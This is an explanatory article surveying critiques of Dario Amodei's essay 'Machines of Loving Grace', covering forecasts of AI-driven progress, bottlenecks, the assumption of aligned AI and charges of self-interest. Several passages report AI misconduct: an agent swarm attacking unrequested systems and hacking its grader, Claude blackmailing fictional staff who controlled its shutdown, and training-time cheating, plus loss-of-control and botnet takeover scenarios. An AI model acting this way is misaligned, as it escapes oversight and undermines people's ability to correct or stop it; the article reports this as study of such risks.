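# Critiques of Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace"

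## What the essay argues

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that artificial intelligence might do. Amodei trained as a biophysicist, worked early in his career on cancer cells and on tools for recording from neurons, and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He took the essay's title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about machines that watch over people. Some readers take the poem's utopia as sincere and others as ironic.

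Amodei had rarely discussed AI's benefits before this essay. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), called him one of the most vocal moguls about AI risk, and he begins by admitting that people sometimes take him for a "doomer". He gives four reasons for saying so little about the benefits. Market forces will deliver most of them anyway, while the risks depend on what people do now, so talking about risk makes more difference. An AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist. He dislikes the way some AI leaders write about the future, like prophets leading their people to salvation. And the small community that discusses radical futures tends to do so in a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, which puts most people off.

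So Amodei was writing mainly for readers outside that community. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a sequel about risks, he says he wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, which neither enthusiasts for faster AI nor advocates of AI safety had done. He also offered the first essay to specialists as a "starting prompt" for a better version. Readers of the drafts included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the journalist Matt Yglesias.

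### Powerful AI

The forecasts all depend on a definition. Amodei avoids the usual term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and full of hype, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He has in mind a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
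- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
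- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarized powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come "as early as 2026" but allowed that it could take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside. His forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so a late arrival would not by itself refute them.

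Amodei has since moved his early date for powerful AI. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was the likely result if the scaling laws held for another year or two. These laws describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power.

### What more intelligence cannot speed up

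Amodei rejects two extreme answers to the question of how quickly a country of geniuses would change the world. The first is that AI would improve itself, solve every problem and transform the world within seconds or days. He replies that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, however intelligent the AI is. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

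To work out what lies between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. He proposes to ask how much faster a task gets done when more or better thinking goes into it and everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence.

Amodei lists five factors that can limit progress on a task even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at the same rate however intelligent the experimenter is. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another under gravity, are too complex to predict far ahead because small errors grow exponentially.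 If an error doubles every hour, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten hours. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as the legal requirement to test drugs in clinical trials. The fifth and hardest limit is physical law, which prevents anything from travelling faster than light, for example.

A bottleneck is a step that more intelligence does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. Amodei expects bottlenecks to dominate at first and to loosen with time. AI might invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to make trials cheaper, and only the physical laws would stay fixed. He plays down self-improvement for the same reason. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but that other factors will still limit what the better AI achieves in the world.

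Amodei's fourth factor, the human one, depends on the AI being aligned. Many things would go faster if somebody broke the law or hurt people, and he writes that an aligned AI would not want to do them. With an unaligned AI, "we're back to talking about risks", which he leaves for elsewhere. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an alignment failure involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance.

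That incident did little damage. A worse outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants the law to require outside testing of the largest models for four risks, including loss of control.

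### The argument from biology

Amodei is most confident about biology, and he argues about it in the most detail. He begins by arguing that powerful AI would do nearly everything biologists do. It would invent new methods, design experiments, and carry them out, either through laboratory robots or by directing people as a professor directs graduate students. He rejects the common view of AI as a tool that only analyses data and so can do nothing about data that are scarce or bad.

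He then observes that a very small number of discoveries, about one a year, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscopy, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a treatment that re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Such tools are powerful because they overcome two of his five limits, complexity and missing data.

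Amodei thinks talent is the main limit on the number of these discoveries. If the limit were slow experiments or money, a country of geniuses would not add much. The same few researchers often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects also tend to be scrappy ones that few people believed in, rather than huge programmes.

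The last step of Amodei's argument is that many discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on others, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that hundreds remain to be made, and that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". As a proof of principle he cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which did far better than decades of careful physical modelling, though only on a narrow problem.

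Amodei argues that AI could speed up progress tenfold, but not a hundredfold. He thinks a century of progress in one year would need too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new equipment. Each experiment takes a certain amount of time, and researchers must run a certain number in sequence to learn what they cannot deduce. Suppose a therapy needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year. A thousand such therapies can advance side by side, but none will be ready in less than five years. Amodei can therefore be open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years and very sceptical of 100 years in one, because parallel work increases the amount of progress without shortening the delay.

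Clinical trials are the obvious bottleneck, and Amodei blames much of their slowness on the small effects of the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so only a very large study can show that it is worth having. In standard trial statistics, the number of patients a study needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as effective needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two would have been enough. If a very effective drug takes around a year from start to finish, and many drugs go through at once, researchers could make a few attempts at each problem in a decade. He adds that doctors and patients generally do use new drugs once they are approved.

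### The forecasts and how firmly he holds them

The main forecasts follow, each with the reservation that Amodei attaches to it.

| Area | Forecast for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may hold out |
| Cancer | Mortality and incidence down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
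| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR may cure most existing cases | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may come last |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | Twice today's, about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it in so short a time |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | He is not an expert in psychiatric disease |
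| Health in poor countries | Perhaps half of the new health benefits reach even the poorest | It would take a huge effort by governments and charities |
| Growth in poor countries | 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of technology | A "dream scenario", not what happens by default |

He supports several of these predictions by extending past trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. He argues that a second doubling of life expectancy would be on trend, since it rose from around 40 to around 75 in the 20th century. For mental illness, he reuses the biology argument and adds that AI research can help neuroscience, because scientists can experiment on artificial networks far more easily than on brains. On an aggressive timeline, the medical predictions would come true between 2031 and 2036, 7 to 12 years after he wrote the essay.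 He expected a minority of readers to find these predictions tame.

Amodei is less confident about economics and politics than about science. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about the economies of poor countries, because corruption, weak institutions and governments' own choices can keep good plans from working. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and seems especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, denies key resources to rivals and shares the benefits with countries that join. He concedes that his hopes for better courts and public services may be "unrealistically utopian".

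Amodei offers hardly any forecast about work. He expects people to stay useful for a while because if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and grows to employ almost everyone. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this stops being true and the present economic system stops making sense. He mentions a universal basic income as a possible part of the answer. He says this question is fuzzier than the others and that he lacks clear answers, but that he is not necessarily more pessimistic about it. He worries less about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from human relationships.

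Amodei says at the start that the whole essay describes what the world might look like "if everything goes *right*". Near the end, he writes that he does not know whether such a world is realistic. But in September 2026, in an essay that called for slower progress in AI, he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, this time counting from the present.

### The critics

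Much of the early debate took place on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, went through the essay part by part in *AI #86* in October 2024 and collected reactions from people including the AI researchers Andrew Critch, Ajeya Cotra and Matthew Barnett. Economists who study growth and productivity have taken up the same questions, as have opponents of an AI race with China, including the physicist Max Tegmark.

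These critics disagree with one another as well as with Amodei. Some expect much slower progress than he forecasts, and others expect much faster progress. Others dispute his assumption that people will control powerful AI, and still others dispute his strategy toward the democracies' rivals.

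## Whether progress would be slower or faster than forecast

Amodei expected some readers to find his forecasts too tame and others to object that extra intelligence would add little. In a footnote, he names the economist Tyler Cowen as a careful thinker who has raised the second concern, though he doubts that Cowen fully holds that view. The essay drew both criticisms. Most of these critics accept his description of powerful AI, at least for the sake of argument, but disagree with him and with each other about how much of the world's work it would speed up.

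### Tyler Cowen's case for slower progress

Cowen agreed with much of the essay, but he wrote in a comment collected by Mowshowitz that October that he sees human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints as "more binding" than Amodei does. He explained his reasons at greater length in *Tyler Cowen*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded at a conference in 2024. Patel asked why AI would not bring economic growth of 20% a year or more.

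Cowen begins with what economists call cost disease. When some industries become more productive, they can pay their workers more. Other industries then have to raise wages to keep their staff, even if their own workers are no more productive, so their prices rise and they take up a growing share of the economy. By Cowen's rough figures, government consumption is 18% of the American economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. Adding the nonprofit sector brings his total to about half. He expects these sectors to use AI badly, and thinks it would take perhaps 30 years for something better to replace them.

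Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers, and that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that cost disease is only one case of a wider problem. Production needs several inputs, and when one becomes plentiful, the others limit output more and adding more of the plentiful one helps less. Amodei reasons the same way about planes and pilots, so he and Cowen share a theory but disagree about the numbers. Cowen's best example is clean water, which much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks even though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

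Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, applies the argument to medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress will be limited by how fast the FDA, the American drug regulator, approves them. He also expects slow adopters, energy shortages and people who hate AI at work to slow progress. He borrows the O-ring model, in which a team's weakest member sets its output. Once AI is very good, the weakest members will be the humans, so cleverer AI will add little to the team's output. This argument has force in a hospital or a ministry but much less where AI works without people, and Cowen himself makes an exception for specialized calculations of that kind.

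He adds evidence from history and markets. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, regardless of what was being invented, and interest rates and share prices showed no sign that traders expected a sudden transformation. Patel replied to the historical point by imagining a farmer in 2000 BC, who could have used the same reasoning to rule out the Industrial Revolution. Cowen said that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. This doesn't answer Patel. Growth had to speed up to reach the rate it has held since 1800, so its steadiness since then is weak evidence about whether it can change again.

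Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. After 30 years, that would make an economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, a modest gain from a change he told Patel would "transform the entire world". But Cowen could be right about growth and Amodei right about fast medical progress, because a cheap pill that prevents Alzheimer's disease might barely raise GDP, or even lower it by cutting spending on care.

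T. Greer, an essayist who writes on history and strategy, doubted that anyone could turn new technology into economic gains within 5 to 10 years. Mowshowitz answered that people who say this tend to list particular inventions and add up their effects, and so never take the idea of a country of geniuses seriously. This is a fair criticism of their method, but it doesn't explain how the geniuses would speed up physical projects such as building a power line.

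### How much difference waiting makes

A simple illustration shows what is at stake. Suppose that a share w of a project's time goes on waiting that intelligence cannot shorten, such as growing cells or following patients, and that AI does everything else k times faster. The project then takes w + (1 − w)/k of its old time, so the speed-up is:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives the following speed-ups:

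| Share of time spent waiting (w) | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Cowen told Patel that a drug that might have taken 20 years will come in 10. If AI makes some of the work 100 times faster (k = 100), that implies that the share of the original time it doesn't speed up (w) is about 50%. Amodei thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, which implies a w of about 4% for the same 20 years of work. Most of their disagreement about medicine is over the size of w.

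The answer probably varies by disease. Amodei's low figure suits an infection or an advanced cancer, where a strong treatment shows its effect within months. It suits prevention much less well, because a trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's has to wait for untreated people to fall ill, however good the drug is. Amodei concedes something similar about ageing, which takes decades, and he hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements in the body that would show early whether a treatment is working. His forecast of a 150-year lifespan depends heavily on finding them.

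The formula also covers only the delay on a single project. Much of the century of progress Amodei predicts comes from running many projects at once. Cowen's point about the FDA applies differently there, because testing ten times as many drugs would take roughly ten times as many trial sites, patients and reviewers, unless the trials became much smaller.

### The case for faster progress

The most common complaint on LessWrong was that Amodei had been too cautious. One commenter saw no argument for why AI would stay only somewhat above the best humans for 5 to 10 years when it could become far smarter, faster and more numerous. The commenter also wanted forecasts of energy and industrial production, since vastly more energy and better computers would make many impossible calculations possible. If those calculations included accurate simulations of cells and bodies, AI could replace some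 of the slow experiments, which would reduce w.

The commenter's own forecast was that energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI that beats top human experts arrives in 2027 and whoever is in charge goes as fast as possible. Production would have to double about every three months for eight years. It would also have to expand into space, because all the sunlight reaching Earth carries only about 9,000 times the energy people now use.

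Paul Crowley, quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly complained that Amodei asks readers to imagine a million Nobel-level experts thinking at 100 times human speed, and then to suppose that nothing out of science fiction happens. Mowshowitz would be very surprised if the economy stayed normal and AI stayed in that range through five years of powerful AI. He also thinks biology could progress faster than Amodei allows, if researchers designed experiments that avoided ethical and regulatory restrictions and a rich society wanted the results badly enough. In 2026 the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* raised the complaint again.

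Amodei anticipated this argument in his tenth footnote, where he wrote that other factors would limit progress however much AI improves itself. The table shows why: if waiting takes up 10% of a project's time, making the rest of the work instant rather than 100 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10 times.

This works only if w stays fixed, which Amodei's critics deny. The LessWrong commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way around the bottlenecks, when AI would put more thought into each one than civilization has put into any subject. Another commenter suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei allows that bottlenecks will loosen but doesn't estimate how quickly, so his tenfold figure is as much a guess about w as about AI.

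The case for faster progress also has a gap, because almost nobody has worked out how hard the predicted technologies would be to make. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits the case into two claims. The first, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible, is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. The second is that enough such AIs could build spectacular technologies within a few years. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, expects near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) a year or two into the process.

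Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating how many AIs there are and how capable they are, and then estimating how long they would need. It knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. That makes a three-month doubling time less absurd than it sounds, at least while land is available. The estimate doesn't cover how long it would take to get the robots or to test a drug.

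### Prediction or preference

Amodei's footnote about "tame" forecasts caused a different kind of trouble. In it, he advises readers who find the essay tame to "touch grass", internet slang for going outside and regaining a sense of proportion. He adds that tameness is good for society, and that the pace he describes is probably close to the most people can absorb without extreme turbulence.

Matthew Barnett objected that a forecaster should say what is likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it. He thought some of Amodei's estimates, such as those for economic growth, were probably too low, though he did not accuse Amodei of dishonesty. He also pointed out that the footnote belongs to a sentence in which Amodei calls his claims "predictions". Another reader replied that Amodei was describing a good future, not forecasting one. Barnett's argument is stronger, because Amodei bases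 his case for a tenfold speed-up on experiments and trials, and a preference for calm does not support that case.

An Anthropic employee who joined the LessWrong discussion offered a reading that reconciles the two: things could go much faster, but humanity probably will not want them to, so they won't. The employee first put the chance of wilder outcomes within the decade, such as nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (solar collectors surrounding a star), at 30 to 40%, given powerful AI built roughly by current methods. After listing reasons for a slower decade, the employee raised the odds of comparably wild outcomes to 50 or 60%. The reasons were these:

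- Alignment methods that work on the first powerful AI may fail on much smarter systems, and replacements may take years to find.
- The AIs may advise people to settle some hard philosophical questions before going further.
- One group may secure a lasting lead and then, being made up largely of ordinary politicians, not want rapid upheaval.
- Experiments, zoning rules and compulsory human checks may simply be slow.
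- AI may help countries to coordinate and agree to slow down.
- Keeping AI aligned while it improves itself may be costly, and people may see little harm in taking their time.

Only the fourth of these is a bottleneck of the kind Amodei analyses. The others mostly require somebody to hold back, and critics in the same discussion asked who would. Slowing a technology with obvious commercial and military value would take unprecedented coordination, and Amodei says powerful market forces drive it. The employee agreed that he should have stated the condition more clearly.

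Amodei's later remarks show how hard that condition is to meet. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison (2025) raised the possibility of 10% annual growth from AI and asked whether the real danger was slowing it down. Amodei said he would rather have 9% growth and buy insurance against the risks. But he thought a pause was impossible because of geopolitical rivals and the trillions of dollars working against even slight restraint. By September 2026, he was calling for slower progress.

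### Growth in poor countries, and work

The 10% growth that Collison mentioned was for the economy in general, while Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% was for poor countries alone. Amodei wrote that it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Income in sub-Saharan Africa was about $2,000 per person when he wrote. At 20% a year, it would reach about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's roughly $13,000, but only about $5,000 after five.

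The essay also treats growth in GDP as growth per person. If the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per head reaches only about $9,700 after ten years. Amodei says much of the rest of the developing world would overtake America's current level of about $75,000 a head. To do that in ten years at 20% annual growth, a country has to start at about $12,100, so the claim holds only for countries that are already nearly as rich as China.

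Amodei's precedent for 10% annual growth is East Asia, where several economies grew at about that rate for decades. When Patel raised China's similar record, Cowen answered that China had started from about $200 per person. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying richer ones, which gives some hope for Africa. But at 10% a year, sub-Saharan Africa would need nearly 20 years to reach China's present income per person, before counting population growth. The other 10% has to come from new technology spreading on its own, and Cowen's example of clean water shows how long even old technology can take to spread.

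Mowshowitz worries less about growth than about what people would do. Amodei expects comparative advantage to help for a while, since people can still earn a living at whatever they are relatively least bad at, even if AI is better at everything. Mowshowitz calls this "pure cope" in the long run, as Amodei more or less admits, and expects it to stop working rather fast. He agrees that people can find meaning in things AI does better, citing chess, but suspects that such pursuits would feel empty without some further purpose.

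### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The economist Matt Clancy observed that people often fail to agree on questions like these even after exchanging information, largely because they fall back on what feels reasonable. He added that a country of geniuses would be so strange that it is hard to know whose intuitions to trust. Two years later, there is at least some evidence on these questions.

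AI now comfortably exceeds one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard puzzles. AI still falls short on another part, working alone for days or weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That share had doubled in seven months, from 23% in March, but a Nobel-level researcher would not fail at about half of such tasks.

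Inventing new methods is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This is the closest test of AI's ability to make discoveries like CRISPR, which Amodei's biology argument depends on. On these results, powerful AI as he defined it has not fully arrived, and his forecast period of 5 to 10 years has not clearly begun.

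The evidence on bottlenecks favours Cowen so far. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. If one treats those figures as speeds, the formula gives a w of about 64%. This estimate is crude because 180% is the top of a range. Still, most of the coding gain did not carry through to releases, even though software developers don't have to wait for cells to grow or regulators to give approval. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan similarly expect AI to keep improving quickly, but its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change.

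Forecasts about medicine will take longer to judge than those about mathematics or programming, because drugs have to be tested on patients and trials can't be reorganized the way programmers' work can. The key measure is the time between finding a very effective drug and getting it approved. Amodei's forecast requires that to fall to about a year, while Cowen expects it to stay much longer.

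## The assumption that AI is under control, and Anthropic's interest in the essay

Critics who argue about the pace of progress mostly accept Amodei's assumption that powerful AI will do the work people give it. He makes this assumption early in the essay, where he writes that an unaligned AI would bring the discussion back to risks, which he then sets aside. Writers on AI safety reply that he has left out the hardest part of the problem, and some suspect that a company selling AI has reasons to leave it out.

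### The can opener

In his review, Mowshowitz compared the essay's assumption of aligned AI to the old joke about an economist stranded on an island with tins of food and no tools, who begins his plan with "assume a can opener". He liked most of the essay and didn't object to the thought experiment, but he worried that readers would forget the assumption. Amodei gives figures and timetables for a world in which people have solved alignment, and a reader can easily take that world for the expected one. Mowshowitz thinks that by default people won't solve alignment.

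He also complained that Amodei never describes how people keep control of AI, so the means of control can change from one part of the essay to another. Amodei writes that AI won't brush human institutions aside because an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. Such an AI has good values and refuses bad requests. Elsewhere Amodei wants democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, which requires an AI that helps a government threaten its enemies. One system could do both if it could tell legitimate defence from crime, as soldiers are supposed to. But somebody would have to decide which governments and orders were legitimate, and Amodei doesn't say who.

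Mowshowitz finds the assumption strangest in the part about politics. Amodei supposes that people have kept control of AI and then asks whether democracies or autocracies will come out ahead, as if the two questions were separate. If control means that the AI obeys whoever runs the datacentre, that person or group gains enormous power, while if it means that the AI follows fixed values, much of the power goes to whoever chose them. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that alignment also has to be cheap enough for nearly every developer to adopt, since one careful company isn't enough if its competitors build powerful AI that nobody controls.

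Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that anyone could sensibly set alignment aside. He compared the essay to a list of the wonderful things people could do if they could shape nuclear explosions as they liked, such as light shows, very precise cutting and aircraft driven by small blasts. In this analogy, building the bomb is the easy part, and nobody knows how to shape the blast. Habryka expected progress to take longer than Amodei did, but his main objection was that Amodei was implicitly forecasting enormous progress in controlling AI. He couldn't see where that progress would come from.

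Mowshowitz thought the comparison went too far but had a point. Developers already steer AI systems well enough for people to use them all day for programming and research, whereas nobody has used a nuclear bomb for carving. But nobody knows whether the same methods will work on systems smarter than the people steering them. Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), thinks it very unlikely that anyone will find a way to control such systems in time. He argues that developers mostly train models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan.

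Tegmark added that a company claiming to have a secret plan for controlling AI would be lying, because a company with a real plan would share it so that the winner's AI would be under control even if it lost the race. He overlooks that a company might keep its plan secret for competitive advantage, since better steering has some commercial value, as Amodei later noted.

Andrew Critch, who worries about AI risk, defended the essay. He said that people need to know what future they are fighting for, and that writing like Amodei's helps AI developers work together. He agreed that it wasn't the best reading for people drafting AI laws, but thought the developers were the more important readers. This defence doesn't fit the essay very well, because Amodei wrote it largely for people outside the field and devotes a good part of it to what governments should do.

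Critch also estimated the odds behind this assumption, giving a 97% chance that people could solve the control problem and a 25% chance that they won't. For the first figure, he referred readers to Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who thinks AI will be fairly easy to control. Mowshowitz took the 25% to be the chance of failure if the problem is solvable, and found it reasonable, depending on how fast developers push ahead. He found the 97% absurd. He had read many of Belrose's arguments and mostly disagreed with them, and he pointed out that Anthropic says it doesn't know how hard alignment will be.

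On that reading, the chance that people solve the problem is 0.97 × 0.75, or about 73%. If tractability were 60% instead, the chance would be 45%. Mowshowitz gave no figure, but he warned that a technical solution might leave other problems of control unsolved. So even a friendly critic's numbers leave about a one-in-four chance that Amodei's forecasts never apply. A reader who wants to know what to expect should discount the forecasts by that much before considering the objections about speed.

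### The charge of self-interest

Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, attacked Amodei personally, calling him another Icarus and another Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He accused Amodei of promoting more capable AI while sweeping an intractable alignment problem "into almost a footnote", and of distracting readers from the "rotten assumption" that alignment can keep pace with capabilities. Critch rejected the comparison with Altman, and Mowshowitz thought Shapira's reaction was understandable but excessive.

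A LessWrong commenter made a more careful case, reporting that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" appeared on Anthropic's website or Amodei's. "Existential" and "existentially" appeared three times in total, once in a description of another organization's work. Anthropic usually used "catastrophic", a word many readers would also apply to $100 million of damage. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned both extinction and disempowerment near the top of a page about its alignment research.

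Yet Amodei had now published a long and readable account of what AI could do for health, poverty and peace. The commenter concluded that the public was getting a heavily filtered version of his beliefs from a company that sells AI. The commenter also doubted that Amodei was simply covering the benefits first and would soon write as thoroughly about the dangers.

The same discussion also included evidence on the other side. Amodei mentioned existential risk as a serious possibility in his written testimony to the Senate in July 2023, and that year he also signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So he hadn't hidden his view. But few people who read a company's website also read Senate testimony, and the commenter's word count is still fair evidence of what Anthropic chose to emphasize.

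The Anthropic employee who joined the discussion was answering a different complaint, that Amodei had left out the stranger futures he might privately expect. The employee said that, as far as they knew, everything in the essay honestly reflected Amodei's beliefs, and that leaving out the wilder possibilities wasn't dishonest in an essay for newcomers. That is a reasonable defense of leaving out Dyson spheres, but a weaker one for leaving out extinction, because a reader who doesn't hear about that risk may misjudge whether anyone should build the technology at all.

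Amodei anticipated the suspicion of self-interest. He wrote that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' slang for promoting what you own. He also said that he and Anthropic would probably keep talking a lot about risks.

Tegmark read Amodei's call for democracies to gain their lead by "scaling quickly" as code for racing, and asked whether it was motivated by a wish to avoid regulation. He did not pursue the question, remarking only that most other industries, from tobacco to oil, have produced creative arguments against regulation.

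That is an insinuation without evidence, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported California's and New York's transparency laws for AI developers. But Mowshowitz writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the company was very reluctant about even modest proposals, and that it had used the argument for light regulation against SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

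People also accuse AI companies of the opposite. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that most of the AI safety movement wants to concentrate AI in a handful of unaccountable big companies. If a company looks self-serving whether it supports or opposes regulation, we can learn little from its interests about whether its arguments are right.

In another LessWrong exchange, two users argued over whether self-interest could explain why anyone would build something that might kill everyone. One pointed out that Amodei and Altman have families, and that no fortune would save them. The other answered that high stakes increase the pressure to rationalize, and described how a company head might do it:

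- Think about the benefits in near, concrete terms.
- Keep the dangers remote by calling them "sci-fi".
- Avoid arguing with the most serious critics.
- Dwell on the fact that other people will go ahead anyway.

This user wanted the heads of AI companies to debate a serious critic in public at least once. Amodei fits part of the description, since he describes the benefits concretely and argues that others would build AI anyway. But he doesn't treat the dangers as remote, and his argument that others would build it could be true even if it is convenient.

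### What Anthropic uses the essay for

There is little evidence that Anthropic cites the essay when defending its strategy of building the most advanced AI in order to make it safe. It presumably would if the essay were mainly an advertisement for that strategy. The clearest example of a text that relies on the essay is Amodei's own sequel. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of powerful AI in full and describes the first essay as the dream of a civilization that has already dealt with the risks.

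Amodei gives a different reason for building AI. He argues that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. That argument would be just as strong if AI's benefits were half as large.

The forecasts may still help the strategy indirectly, because people will accept more risk for a larger benefit. But Amodei has also used them to support caution. His September 2026 essay calling for slower progress repeats the forecast about curing disease. Tegmark quotes the 2024 essay at length as a case for racing, but the passage he quotes comes from its plan for the democracies, not its chapters on medicine.

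### Amodei's essay on risks

*The Adolescence of Technology* largely answers the LessWrong commenter's complaint. The commenter doubted that a thorough account of AI's dangers would come soon, and this one came 15 months after *Machines of Loving Grace*. It runs to 38 pages, according to Axios, and Amodei writes openly about AI exterminating humanity.

Amodei also now presents his metaphorical country of geniuses, which was a workforce in 2024, as a possible threat. He asks readers to imagine that they are a national security adviser and that a country of 50 million such geniuses has just appeared. An adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, because it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

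Amodei rejects the view that AI will simply do what its makers train it to do. He cites laboratory tests in which Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Other developers' models often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left cheating possible. Claude cheated and then began to misbehave in other ways, which Amodei attributes to its having decided it was a "bad person". The misbehaviour stopped when the researchers told Claude that cheating was welcome during training.

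Others think that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. They argue that training on many kinds of tasks teaches an AI that power helps with nearly all of them, and that it will apply this lesson in the real world at people's expense. Amodei replies that they mistake a vague argument for a proof. He says they imagine an AI single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He denies that anyone can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable or even probable.

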